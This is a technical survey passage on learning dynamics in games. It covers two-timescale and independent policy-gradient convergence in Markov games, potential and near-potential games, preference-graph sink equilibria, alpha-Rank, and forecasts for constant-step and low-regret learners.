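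Changing states complicate the ordering of timescales, because a learner updates its estimates only for the state it is in. A nominally fast estimate in a rarely visited state can lag behind a slow one in a frequently visited state. Convergence proofs therefore assume that play keeps returning to every state, and some also restrict how fast the step sizes may shrink with the number of visits.

### Plain policy gradient with a slow and a fast player

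Daskalakis and colleagues use no critic. Both players run REINFORCE, but at different speeds. Player x tries to minimize the total reward and learns slowly, while player y tries to maximize it and learns fast. Each player also explores by taking a random action with small probability. For a target accuracy ε, the theorem sets the following values, up to constants that depend on the game.

| | Slow player x | Fast player y |
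|---|---|---|
| **Step size** | ε^10.5 | ε^6 |
| **Probability of a random action** | ε | ε² |

Write Φ(x) for the slow player's worst-case loss, meaning the expected total reward when the opponent best-responds to x. If xᵢ is the slow player's policy in episode i, the guarantee is

E[ (1/N) · Σᵢ Φ(xᵢ) ] − minₓ Φ(x) ≤ ε,

after a number of episodes N that is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, 1/ζ and C. Here ζ is the smallest probability that the game stops at any step. The mismatch coefficient C measures how much more often play visits a state when one player best-responds than the starting distribution does. It is infinite if best responses lead to states where an episode never starts.

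The appendix gives the full formula for N, the number of episodes, which grows like ε^(−12.5), ζ^(−48.5) and C^17.5. At ε = 0.1, the fast player's step is about 32,000 times the slow player's, and the ε factor in N is about 3 trillion on its own. Halving ε multiplies N by about 5,800. Daskalakis and colleagues did not try to optimise these exponents and say they can almost certainly be improved. The bound shows that polynomially many episodes are enough, but it is of no use for planning a training run.

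The proof treats the fast player as an approximate best responder. If y always best-responded, x would be minimising the single function Φ. This function can have kinks, as it does in matching pennies, where Φ is |2p − 1| and the kink is at p = ½, so the proof works with a smoothed version, the Moreau envelope. The proof requires y's payoff to be close to that of a best response, but y's policy need not be close to one. The theorem can therefore cover plain policy gradient in finite games, where Borkar's assumption fails because the best response jumps. The gradient-dominance property from the first section implies that a policy where the slope of Φ is small is nearly optimal for x.

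Matching pennies also shows why the guarantee leaves out the fast player. For players who adjust their probabilities directly, the previous section's bound of ½/√κ on the slow player's swing keeps that player's worst-case loss below 1/√κ, or 0.1 at κ = 100. The fast player may still swing so far that it always shows one side, and an opponent could then win every round. To get a good policy for both players, one can run the algorithm a second time with the roles reversed.

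The guarantee also applies to an average over the run. An iterate picked uniformly at random has an expected excess loss of at most ε. With ε = 0.01, the excess is therefore above 0.1 in at most a tenth of episodes on average, but the last iterate could be among them.

### Are two speeds necessary?

Daskalakis and colleagues call the two-speed rule necessary because plain gradient steps at equal rates are known to cycle in single-state games such as matching pennies. They prove no lower bound for other methods, and they leave open whether extra-gradient steps converge when both players use the same constant rate. In their experiments, extra-gradient converged in two single-state games and in randomly generated games with several states.

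The obstacle to a proof is that the gradient may point away from the equilibrium. The usual convergence argument for extra-gradient needs a point that the gradient field never points away from. Daskalakis and colleagues give a one-state counterexample, which with their constants set to 0.1 and ½ has these rewards and stopping probabilities:

| | y: action 1 | y: action 2 | Chance that the game stops |
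|---|---|---|---|
| **x: action 1** | −1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **x: action 2** | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, both players choose action 2. Suppose both choose action 1 with probability 0.9. The gradient then raises x's probability of action 1 at a rate of 2.8 and lowers y's at a rate of 1.8, so the joint policy moves away from the equilibrium. Even plain gradient flow at equal speeds eventually reaches the equilibrium, because y's probability of action 1 falls at every joint policy, and once it is below 0.095, x's falls too. The failed condition is therefore weak evidence about whether learners converge in this game.

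Sayin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later settled part of the question in *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games*, proving convergence for two players who use the same rule and step sizes. They also describe a method by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues that takes optimistic gradient steps and has last-iterate convergence rates, but requires players to agree to keep their policies fixed over certain intervals.

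### Equal players with slow value estimates

In the algorithm of Sayin and colleagues, each player keeps an estimate q(s, a) for each of its own actions in each state, and an estimate v(s) of each state's value. It never sees the opponent's actions. In state s it plays a softmax of its q-estimates with temperature τ. After choosing action a, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, it updates

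q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + (α / π(a|s)) · ( r + γ·v(s′) − q(s, a) )

v(s) ← v(s) + β · ( Σₐ π(a|s)·q(s, a) − v(s) ).

Dividing by π(a|s) makes the estimates for rare and common actions move equally fast on average. The ratio β/α tends to zero as the number of visits to the state grows. The policy responds immediately to the q-estimates, so there is no separate actor. The rule is not a policy gradient, but natural policy gradient with an entropy bonus has the same rest points in a fixed stage game.

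Because v changes slowly, the players face nearly the same stage game for a long time. If that game is zero-sum, smoothed responses converge when both players learn at equal speeds, and the values then approximately follow Shapley's method. But each player keeps its own v, and the two estimates need not add up to zero, so the stage games are not exactly zero-sum during learning. Sayin and colleagues construct a function that still decreases along the flow, and use it to show that the sum of the estimates goes to zero.

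If the temperature settles at a positive floor τ, the final error in the values is at most τ times a factor that grows roughly like 1/(1−γ)². The simulations used γ = 0.6, five states with three actions per player in each, rewards of at most 1 in size, and a floor of 0.0002. With these settings, the bound is about 0.007 for the values and about 0.05 for weighted averages of past policies. At γ = 0.9, the same floor would give a bound of 0.09 for the values.

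A temperature that goes to zero removes the error, but it has to fall extremely slowly. In the simulation with a vanishing temperature, the temperature starts at 0.07. By its formula, it is still 0.066 after a million visits to a state and takes about 10⁹⁸ visits to halve. The theorem gives no rate, and *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2024) lists finding one as future work.

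Convergence does not require equal step sizes, at least for a related learning rule. Sayin and Cetiner (2022), in *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, study players who observe each other's actions, know their own payoffs and the transition probabilities, and best-respond to the opponent's past play in each state. Let the slower player's step size for beliefs be a fraction d₁ of the faster player's, and let d₂ be the corresponding fraction for values. The slower player may differ between the two. Sayin and Cetiner prove convergence to equilibrium if the discount factor γ is less than d₁·d₂.

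The condition comes from the mismatch between the players' value estimates. Discounting shrinks the mismatch by a factor γ at each update, while unequal speeds can magnify it by up to 1/(d₁d₂), so the proof requires γ/(d₁d₂) to be below 1. In Sayin and Cetiner's example, the two fractions are 0.9 and 0.95, and their product, 0.855, exceeds the discount factor of 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and the value steps are equal, the players' belief steps must differ by less than 10%.

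The condition is sufficient, but the proof does not show that learning fails without it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a speed difference always helps. The theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues requires one player to be much faster than the other, whereas this proof requires the players to have similar speeds and the large difference in speed to be within each player.

### Potential games and strict equilibria

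A Markov potential game has a function of the joint policy that changes by exactly as much as a player's own value whenever that player alone changes policy, for every starting state. A game can have a potential in each state and still not be a Markov potential game. Suppose two players show coins in a first state, where neither is paid. If the coins match, play moves to a state where player 2 pays 1 to player 1. Otherwise it moves to a state where player 1 pays 1 to player 2. The game ends after either payment. No action affects the immediate payoff in any state, so each state trivially has a potential. But the whole game is matching pennies with delayed payment, and gradient learners cycle in it.

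When the whole game does have a potential, no separation of speeds is needed. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (Fox, McAleer and colleagues, 2021) proves that the players' current policies converge to an equilibrium if they all take natural-gradient steps of the same small, constant size with exact gradients. These steps together amount to one natural-gradient step on the potential, which therefore never falls. The players may reach different equilibria from different starting points.

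The step size must be below (1−γ)³ / (27·n²·A²·M), where n is the number of players, A the largest number of actions, and M ≥ 1 a mismatch coefficient. With two players, two actions and γ = 0.9, this limit is at most about 0.0000023. Some limit is unavoidable because multiplicative weights can be chaotic in one-state potential games when steps are large.

For games without such structure there are local results. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria*, consider an equilibrium π* where the joint gradient field F pulls nearby policies back strongly enough:

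F(π) · (π − π*) ≤ −μ · ‖π − π*‖², for some μ > 0 and every π near π*.

Policy-gradient learners that start close enough to such a point converge to it with a probability as close to 1 as desired. With REINFORCE estimates and suitable step sizes, their distance from it shrinks like n^(−1/4) over n episodes. If the equilibrium is strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse, a small change to the projection step makes the players reach it exactly after finitely many episodes. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is a strict equilibrium. These results apply to the policies the players actually use, without averaging.

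The condition excludes mixed equilibria. If a player mixes two actions at equilibrium, both are equally good against the others' policies. Shifting probability from one to the other does not change that player's payoff, so the gradient does not push the policy back and the left-hand side is zero. The equilibrium of matching pennies fails the condition for this reason. By the same argument, only strict equilibria seem to satisfy the condition, although Giannou and colleagues treat the two cases separately and say they know of no argument that closes the gap between them.

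### Games that are close to a potential game

Most games are neither zero-sum nor potential games. For general games, Maheshwari, Wu and Sastry (2024), in *Convergence of Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithm in General-sum Markov Games*, prove convergence to a set whose size depends on the game's distance from a potential game. A function Φ of the joint policy is a near-potential with closeness δ if, whenever one player i changes its policy from πᵢ to πᵢ′,

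| change in Φ − change in player i's value | ≤ δ · ‖πᵢ′ − πᵢ‖.

Every finite game has such a function, because Φ = 0 qualifies with δ = R/(1−γ)², where R is the largest reward. A useful bound, however, needs a small δ. In matching pennies, Φ = 0 gives δ = √2, and no function does better, because the gradient field circulates around the square of joint policies, which the gradient of a function cannot do.

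In this algorithm, each player estimates the payoffs of its own actions on the fast timescale. On the slow timescale, it moves its policy part of the way towards the action that currently has the highest estimated payoff, so the actor takes best-response steps instead of gradient steps. The slow motion follows a differential inclusion, along which Φ rises whenever some player could gain more than about Z·δ by deviating. The constant Z increases with the square of the number of players, the square root of the number of states, and the difficulty of reaching states. Exploration adds another term.

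A similar calculation works for plain policy gradient away from the edges of the policy set. With n players, the joint gradient F differs from the gradient of Φ by at most δ√n, so Φ rises at a rate of at least ‖F‖·(‖F‖ − δ√n). Φ can fall only where ‖F‖ is smaller than δ√n.

If matching pennies with stakes of 0.01 is added to a coordination game in which both players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, the coordination game's potential is a near-potential for the combined game, with δ = 0.014. With one state and negligible exploration, Z is 5.7, so Φ rises wherever a player could gain more than 0.08. Stakes ten times larger raise this threshold tenfold to 0.8, which makes the guarantee almost empty because no player can gain much more than 1.

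Their first theorem is that the learners approach the set of policies where Φ is at least as high as at the worst approximate equilibrium. That set can be large. In the coordination game without added stakes, the mixed equilibrium has potential ½, and half of all joint policies have at least that potential.

The second theorem is much sharper. If the game has finitely many equilibria and δ is small enough, the learners end up near a single equilibrium. The bound on their distance from it shrinks with δ. For the coordination game, this bound is proportional to √δ when δ is small, so a game four times closer to a potential game has a bound half as large.

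### One rule for competition and cooperation

A learner may not know whether it faces an opponent or a partner. Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, prove that one payoff-based rule converges both in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of players share a reward. A fast critic estimates the payoff of each action, an actor moves part of the way towards its best response, and a slow critic tracks the long-run value of each state. Their step sizes at stage k are about k^(−ρ₁), k^(−ρ₂) and k^(−1) respectively, with ½ < ρ₁ < ρ₂ < 1.

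The actor's target always includes a random action with probability θ. In the limit, no player can gain more than

2θR / (1−γ)²

by changing its policy, where R is the largest expected reward. For R = 1, γ = 0.6 and θ = 0.01 this is 0.125. At γ = 0.9 it is 2, on a scale where values lie between −10 and 10. The theorem assumes that play can move from any state to any other in one step, whatever the players do. Donmez and colleagues only sketch the proof for zero-sum games, which follows the earlier work of Sayin and colleagues.

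The shared-reward case needs a new argument, because such games can have several equilibria with different values, and Shapley's method may not contract. The proof shows that the value estimates almost never fall, so they must converge. It also restricts the step sizes further, to ρ₂ ≥ 1.5ρ₁ and ρ₁ + ρ₂ > 1.5, so ρ₂ must exceed 0.9. The actor's steps are then less than four times the slow critic's after a million stages. The theorem is about the limit, and with so little separation it gives hardly any information about a run of ordinary length.

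Although this actor has no entropy bonus, it does not cycle in zero-sum games. Ozdaglar and colleagues review Christopher Harris's proof of this for one state. Under continuous best-response motion, the sum of what each player could gain by switching policies decays exponentially. In matching pennies at p = 0.6 and q = 0.75, the sum is 0.7, and after three units of time it is 0.035. The damping comes from the step towards the best response, which includes a pull away from the current policy that policy gradient lacks. Donmez and colleagues credit Dongsheng Ding and colleagues (2022) with proving that independent policy gradient converges in both zero-sum and potential games.

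### What damping costs

Random exploration alone does not damp the cycles of gradient learners. If both players in matching pennies play at random a fixed share of the time, player 1's payoff is still (2x−1)(2y−1), multiplied by a constant below 1. The learners still follow closed orbits, but more slowly. In the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues, exploration only controls the variance of the gradient estimates.

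An entropy bonus damps the cycle but shifts the equilibrium, and the shift does more harm in games with changing states. In the two-state game from the start of this section, suppose both players use natural policy gradient with a bonus of strength τ in state A, while slow critics track the values of the payoffs alone. The table shows how much closer each lap brings the learners to their resting point and how much each player could gain there by switching to a best response.

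| τ | Distance removed per lap | Player 1's possible gain | Player 2's possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 0.125 | 0.143 |
| 0.01 | 5% | 0.013 | 0.014 |

At τ = 0.1 the players show heads with probabilities 0.428 and 0.414 instead of 0.42. Player 1's best deviation gains only 0.012 in a single round. But by always showing tails, player 1 keeps the game in state A and gains this amount every round, which at γ = 0.9 adds up to ten times as much. This accumulation is also why the error bounds of Sayin and colleagues and of Donmez and colleagues contain powers of 1/(1−γ).

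Shrinking the damping during the run can remove the shift, as the fading penalty of Fiegel and colleagues does in one-state games. Zhang obtains the same t^(−1/4) rate for the current policies in zero-sum games with states. Because one-state games are a special case, the lower bound of Fiegel and colleagues still applies, and no method with the same information can guarantee a faster rate with high probability, apart from logarithmic factors.

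For comparison, *Fast Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* cites a rate of k^(−1/3) for an earlier descent-ascent version of policy gradient in zero-sum Markov games. Ignoring constants and the size of the game, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds at a rate of t^(−1/4) and 3 trillion episodes under the 2020 bound of Daskalakis and colleagues, which covers only the slow player's average.

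## Reading the possible limits from the payoff table

The limit-set theorem narrows down where a run can end, but finding the candidates usually takes simulation or a separate calculation for each game. When the flow is the replicator dynamic, as it is for natural policy gradient on softmax policies, the payoff table gives part of the answer directly.

The idea comes from *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (2018). Papadimitriou and Piliouras object to using Nash equilibrium as the outcome of a game because a game often has many equilibria, with no agreed way to choose among them, and computing even one appears to take exponential time. They propose instead to use the states that learning keeps returning to, with a pure Nash equilibrium as a special case. The impossibility theorems in the earlier section were published after this paper and strengthen its argument by showing that in some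 games, no learning rule in a very broad class converges to the equilibria.

### Arrows between cells

The preference graph is the tool for reading the possible limits from the payoff table. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) surveys these graphs. Every cell of the table is a node. Two cells that differ in only one player's action have an arrow between them, pointing to the cell where that player earns more. If the player earns the same in both, arrows run in both directions. A sink equilibrium, or sink, is a set of cells in which arrows lead from each cell to every other, directly or through other cells, and no arrow leads out of the set. Michel Goemans and colleagues introduced the concept in 2005. Every game has at least one sink, and a sink with a single cell is a pure Nash equilibrium.

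In matching pennies, the losing player in each cell gains by switching sides. The four arrows therefore form a cycle, so the only sink is the whole table.

In a coordination game where both players earn 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise, two arrows leave each mismatched cell, one for each player, and none leave the matched cells. The two matched cells are therefore separate sinks. The mixed equilibrium, where each player plays both actions with equal probability, is not in the graph.

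In Shapley's game, the ties noted earlier connect the six-cell cycle to the other three cells, so the only sink is the whole table. Changing the payoffs in those three cells from 0 to −0.01 removes the ties and leaves 18 arrows. Six form the cycle and the other twelve lead into it from the three cells, so the cycle is the only sink.

### What the sinks determine

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink. In their proof, an action with zero probability stays at zero, so play that starts on an edge or face of the policy space stays there. The flow also preserves volume in the space of score differences, as in the recurrence proof for zero-sum games, so no attractor can lie entirely in the interior. Every attractor must therefore touch a face. The same argument applies on that face, and repeating it leads to a single cell of the payoff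 table.

The attractor must also contain every cell that the arrows lead to from that cell. On the edge between two neighbouring cells, only one player is mixing, and the flow runs towards the cell that player prefers. An attractor that contains the worse cell must therefore contain the whole edge and the better cell. If the player is indifferent, an attractor that contains either cell must also contain the whole edge and the other cell. This is because every point of the edge is then a rest point, and an attractor cannot attract a rest point outside itself. Following the arrows eventually leads into a sink, which the attractor must contain completely.

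Every smallest attractor contains a sink, and two different smallest attractors cannot overlap, so a game has at most as many of them as it has sinks. Flows in general can have infinitely many. Finding the sinks takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table.

A two-player zero-sum game has exactly one sink, and its only attractor is the sink's span, the set of joint policies that put positive probability only on cells of the sink. If some equilibrium uses every action, the sink is the whole table and the attractor is the whole policy space. This is correct for matching pennies, where closed orbits fill the policy space, but it does not narrow down where the learners can settle.

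The attractor can also be much larger than the region where runs end up. Suppose player 2 in matching pennies gets a third action, which is to show tails and pay a fee of ½ that player 1 does not receive. Showing tails for free is always better, so the probability of the third action falls like e^(−t/2) relative to that of free tails, and every run that starts with all actions in use ends up in ordinary matching pennies. But at (heads, heads) player 2 gains 1.5 by switching to the third action, so the arrows lead from any of the six cells to any other, and the only attractor is the whole policy space. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, give a game of this kind. The attractor is larger because it must draw in all nearby points at a common rate, and runs starting close to the edges take arbitrarily long to drop the third action.

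### Sources inside a sink

Biggar and Shames had already conjectured that, in every game, each attractor contains exactly one sink and each sink lies in an attractor. They had also made the stronger conjecture that the attractors are exactly the spans of the sinks. The zero-sum result confirmed both conjectures for zero-sum games, but Biggar and Papadimitriou disproved them for games in general.

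The stronger conjecture fails if a large game contains a coordination game among some of its actions. Suppose a sink contains the matched cells (A,A) and (B,B) and the mismatched cell (A,B), which arrows reach through other actions, but doesn't contain (B,A). Among these four cells, each player gains by switching away from (A,B). If player 1 starts by choosing A and player 2 by choosing B, each with probability 0.99, they shift at the same rate and the flow carries them to the even mix. This happens however close to (A,B) they start along the same path, so an attractor that contains (A,B) must also contain the even mix. But the even mix gives positive probability to (B,A), so it lies outside the span of the sink.

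Biggar and Papadimitriou call a cell like (A,B) a local source. A mixed policy is also a local source if it is a rest point in the span of the sink and there is a subgame, not wholly inside the span, in which every player gains by switching to any action it is not using. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the span of a sink with a local source is never an attractor.

Their counterexample to the weaker conjecture has three players with three, three and two actions. The important part is a subgame in which each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1 and nothing otherwise. From the cell 000, any player gains by switching to 1, and after that nobody gains by switching, so no path of arrows leads from 000 to 111. The flow does get there. If all three players choose 1 with the same probability w, then

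dw/dt = w(1−w)(1−2w)²,

which is never negative. One trajectory runs from w = 0 up to the rest point w = ½, and another from there to w = 1. Any attractor that contains 000 must therefore contain 111. The remaining actions of the game put these two cells in different sinks, so the first sink has no attractor of its own.

Few runs would take this route. If xᵢ is player i's probability of choosing 1, the ratio between any two players' values of xᵢ(1−xᵢ) stays constant along the flow. A player who starts slightly more likely than the others to choose 1 therefore passes ½ first, and the other two then fall back towards 0. Without noise, almost every trajectory of the subgame that starts near 000 ends in a neighbouring cell where only one player chooses 1. That cell belongs to the first sink.

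The same construction is impossible in a two-player game, because if a subgame has both a source and a sink, a path of arrows always connects them. Biggar and Papadimitriou instead link several trajectories that lead from a cell in one sink, through the mixed rest points of three 2×2 subgames, to a cell in the other sink. The direction of some links depends on the sizes of the gains, because the flow between two of these rest points runs towards whichever is an equilibrium of the 2×3 subgame that contains both. With suitable payoffs, all the links point the same way, and the game has two sinks but only one attractor.

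### When the sizes of the gains matter

For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou also give a simple test that guarantees the span of a sink is an attractor. They check every 2×2 subgame with exactly three cells in the sink. In Shapley's game with −0.01 in the cells outside the cycle, the first two actions of each player form one such subgame.

| | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|
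| **Player 1: action 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | −0.01, −0.01 (outside the sink) | 1, 0 |

To test a subgame, we add up what each player would gain by switching alone, within the subgame, from the cell diagonally opposite the outside one, here (1,2). Player 1 gains 1 and player 2 loses 1, so the sum is 0. The subgame is pseudoconvex if the sum is not positive, and the sink is pseudoconvex if all such subgames are. Shapley's game has six such subgames, all with a sum of 0, so its cycle is pseudoconvex. The sink in the coordination example is not, because each player would gain 1 by leaving (A,B) alone, which makes the sum 2.

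The sum is the rate at which the outside cell becomes more likely while play is near the opposite cell. Near (1,2), player 1's probability of action 2 grows like e^t and player 2's probability of action 1 shrinks like e^(−t), so the probability of the outside cell (2,1), which is their product, stays constant. If player 1 won 3 instead of 1 at (2,2), the probability of the outside cell would grow like e^(2t). Sinks of two-player zero-sum games always pass the test.

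*What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) applies the same sum to games with any number of players. It computes the sum for every pair of a cell β in the set and a cell α outside it, where each player's term is its gain from switching alone from its action in β to its action in α. If no sum is positive and no arrow leaves the set, the set's span is an attractor of the replicator dynamic. In Jordan's three-player game, with payoffs of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, every sum is 0 or −1, so the theorem covers its six-cell cycle as well as Shapley's.

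Neither test is a necessary condition. If player 1 wins 3 at (2,2), the sum for that subgame is 2, but Shapley's cycle still attracts because Biggar and Papadimitriou's earlier theorem on cycles does not depend on the sizes of the gains.

For sinks that are not cycles, the arrows may not determine where the learners settle. Abbadi and colleagues construct a game with three players and two actions each in which seven of the eight cells form the only sink. The middle of one face, where two players mix, is a local source, although no single cell is. There the third player gains by moving towards the missing cell before the other two have moved far enough to prevent it. Trajectories that start with every action in use leave the sink's span under every follow-the-regularised-leader learner they study. They also give four games that have the same graph and differ in one payoff, but whose trajectories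 end on different faces of the policy space. It is not known whether every sink that fails to attract under the replicator dynamic has a local source, pure or mixed.

When the set is a subgame, meaning all combinations of some actions of each player, the arrows are enough to determine whether it attracts nearby runs. Abbadi and colleagues prove that, in games without ties, the span of a subgame attracts nearby runs exactly when no arrow leaves the subgame. This result also holds for the whole family of learners. The smallest case is a strict equilibrium, where the subgame contains one action for each player.

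### Chances and rankings

When a game has several sinks, the graph does not determine which one a run will reach. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) estimates the probability of reaching each sink from a given starting cell. It replaces the flow with a random walk that takes each arrow with a probability proportional to the gain. Ties count as arrows that the walk takes extremely rarely. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the probability of ending in each sink. In one of the paper's examples, a pure Nash equilibrium belongs to no sink because a player can leave it through a tie.

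In a coordination game, suppose both players earn 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. From a mismatched cell, one player gains 2 by switching to A and the other gains 1 by switching to B, so the walk reaches (A,A) with probability 2/3. From a random cell, it reaches (A,A) with probability (1 + 0 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4, or about 58%.

For mixed starting policies, Hakim and colleagues use simulation. They draw a joint policy at random, run a noisy learning rule from it several times, and record where the runs end, repeating this until the estimated distribution is within about 1% of its final value. They call the rule the noisy replicator dynamics, but each step moves a fixed distance in the direction of the best response, plus random noise, so it is not exactly natural policy gradient. For the replicator flow without noise, this coordination game has an exact solution.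 The border between the two basins is the curve p(1−p)² = q(1−q)² that passes through the mixed equilibrium at p = q = 1/3 and joins the two mismatched corners, where p and q are the players' probabilities of A. The basin of (A,A) covers 74% of the square.

The walk can differ a lot from the flow even for runs that start near a cell. Suppose the players start near a mismatched cell, with each giving its other action a random probability between 0 and 1%. The flow then reaches (A,A) in 99.7% of cases, because the player with the larger gain almost always switches first. The walk reaches it in two thirds of cases.

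Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, use a similar walk to rank trained agents. Each action in the table is a finished agent, such as one version of the Go program AlphaGo, and the payoffs are results from matches between them. For each player in the game there is a population of m copies of one agent. Now and then a different agent appears in one population and either takes it over or dies out. If the newcomer earns Δ more than the current agent, it takes over with probability

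(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−mαΔ)),

or 1/m if Δ is 0. The parameter α sets how strongly payoffs matter. With m = 50 and α = 0.1, the probability is 9.6% for a gain of 1, 2% for a tie, and 0.07% for a loss of 1. As α grows, moves against the arrows become vanishingly rare and the walk spends almost all its time in sinks. The ranking is the order of the agents by the share of time that the walk spends on each. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest raising α until the ranking stops changing.

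In the coordination game above, the three methods give different answers.

| Calculation | Share of (A,A) |
|---|---|
| Random walk of Hakim and colleagues, starting in a random cell | 58% |
| Replicator flow, starting from a random joint policy | 74% |
| α-Rank with m = 50 and α = 0.1 | 99.3% |

The first two numbers are probabilities that a single run ends at (A,A). The third is a share of time in a process that never stops, in which rare newcomers keep moving the populations between the two equilibria. Learners with shrinking steps settle at one equilibrium, so the third number does not predict their behavior.

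### What the arrows leave out

The graph does not depend on how fast each player learns. In the replicator flow, making one player learn κ times as fast has the same effect as multiplying that player's payoffs by κ, which changes no arrow. Results that depend only on the arrows therefore hold at every fixed speed ratio, and Shapley's cycle remains an attractor however much faster one player learns. But the ratio changes the chance of reaching each sink, as it did in the battle of the sexes, and it can make a pseudoconvex sink fail the test.

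With an entropy bonus, the graph no longer determines the possible limits, because the players keep every action in use and the flow no longer rests at the cells. Shapley's players can settle at the even mix if their speeds differ enough, even though the arrows are unchanged. These theorems also do not cover the ordinary softmax gradient, which is outside the family of learners that Abbadi and colleagues study.

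Games with changing states have no single payoff table of manageable size. One could treat every deterministic policy as an action, but with ten states and two actions per state, each player has 1,024 policies, and a two-player table has over a million cells. A learner also mixes separately in each state, so its motion is not the replicator dynamic on that table. Building a graph for each state does not help either. In matching pennies with delayed payment, the first state's table contains only ties, although the learners cycle. Payoff tables also become too large when there are many players. When each player's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, a short description replaces the table, but Hakim and colleagues point out that finding the sinks from it is PSPACE-complete, and so almost certainly intractable in general.

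For neural-network policies, α-Rank avoids the problem by comparing a short list of finished agents. Its arrows show which agent on the list would do better against the others. But a gradient step on one of those networks produces a new agent that is not in the table.

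## What can be forecast about a long run

Even when no theorem says that learners reach an equilibrium, several narrower forecasts are possible. Each has its own requirements.

| Forecast | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The set a run approaches | Shrinking steps, a bounded run, and knowledge of the flow's chain-transitive sets |
| The share of time in each region | A long-run distribution into which the learning process settles |
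| Average payoffs | Low regret for every player |
| The time to return near an equilibrium | A pull towards the equilibrium that outweighs the noise |
| The chance of each outcome across runs | The distribution of starting policies, and usually many simulated runs |

The limit-set theorem gives the first forecast, but most people who train agents keep the step size constant. The theorem then no longer applies because the noise never dies out, and it is more useful to forecast the share of time the learners spend near an equilibrium.

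### Constant steps and persistent noise

Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Learning Under Uncertainty*, study this case for learners who follow the regularised leader, a family that includes natural policy gradient on softmax policies. Their results depend on whether the game is strongly monotone, which means that for some μ > 0

(F(z′) − F(z)) · (z′ − z) ≤ −μ‖z′ − z‖²

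for all joint policies z and z′. Wherever the joint policy moves, the gradients change so as to push it back. If the left-hand side is always zero, as in matching pennies, the game is null-monotone and the gradients only rotate.

In their simplest strongly monotone game, two players each choose a number, and each player's gradient pulls its own number back to 0. With continuous-time noise of size σ, the pair settles into a bell-shaped distribution around the equilibrium. Its mean squared distance from the equilibrium is σ², and it is further than r from the equilibrium for a fraction e^(−r²/σ²) of the time. If the players start at distance d, the mean time they take to come within r is at most (d² − r²) / (2(r² − σ²)), provided r is greater than σ. For σ = 0.1, d = 1 and r = 0.2, this bound is 16 units of time, compared with the 1.6 units they would take without noise. In the long run, they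 spend 98% of their time within 0.2 of the equilibrium.

A run in a strongly monotone game also returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, so it keeps leaving the equilibrium. These departures hardly matter in this example, because the share of time the run spends more than distance 1 from the equilibrium is e^(−100), or about 4·10⁻⁴⁴.

For the objective xy, the same noise adds 2σ² to the mean squared distance in every unit of time, and no long-run distribution exists. From distance 1, a run reaches distance ½ before distance 100 with probability 87%. But the mean time for a run to move any fixed amount closer to the equilibrium than it started is infinite, because the runs that first move far away take so long to return. The average return time over a few simulated runs would look finite, but it would not estimate the true mean.

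For learners with a constant step size η, Lotidis and colleagues bound the mean number of steps until the run comes within r of the equilibrium. If it starts further away than r, the bound is

D / ( μη(r² − r₀²) ), where r₀² = ηC / (μK) and r > r₀.

D measures the starting distance. For gradient steps taken directly on the players' choices, it is half the square of that distance. C is the variance of the noise plus a constant that depends on the payoffs. K measures the curvature of the penalty that defines the learning rule, and is 1 for direct steps. In the long run, at least a fraction 1 − r₀²/r² of the steps fall within r.

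Take μ = K = C = 1, a starting distance of 1 from equilibrium and r = 0.2. With η = 0.01, the run comes within 0.2 of equilibrium after at most 1,667 steps on average, and then spends at least 75% of its steps within that distance. With η = 0.005, these bounds become 2,857 steps and 87.5%. With a smaller step size, the run stays closer to equilibrium but takes longer to get there.

The result about shares of time requires an equilibrium away from the edges and noise with a continuous component. REINFORCE estimates in matching pennies fail the second condition because they take only four values at any joint policy, but adding a little Gaussian noise is enough to meet it.

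No finite game is strongly monotone without some extra term in the payoffs. If z and z′ differ only in one player's policy, the left-hand side is zero, because that player's payoff is linear in its own probabilities and its gradient is therefore the same at both points. An entropy bonus or a penalty adds the curvature needed. In matching pennies with the earlier penalties λ(p−½)² and λ(q−½)², μ is 2λ. The mean squared distance of REINFORCE players from the equilibrium settles near 2η/(λ − 4η), where the 4η arises because finite steps push the players outward. At λ = 1 the root-mean-square distance is 0.14 for η = 0.01 and 0.10 for η = 0.005. At λ = 0.1 and η = 0.01 the formula gives 0.58, but the edges of the square are only 0.5 away, so the noise pushes the players against them.

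### What low regret guarantees

Forecasting average payoffs requires much weaker assumptions. Suppose that no player's average regret over a run exceeds ε, meaning that no fixed action would have earned any player more than ε extra per round. The frequencies of joint actions over the run then form an ε-approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. This follows from the definitions for any number of players and any payoffs.

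If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and a player sees what each of its A actions would have earned, multiplicative weights with a constant step size η keeps its regret below

ln(A)/(ηT) + η/8

after T rounds, whatever the other players do. With 100 actions, η = 0.06 and 10,000 rounds the bound is 0.015. In a longer run it levels off at η/8, or 0.0075. The players' relative speeds do not matter, since each bound holds separately.

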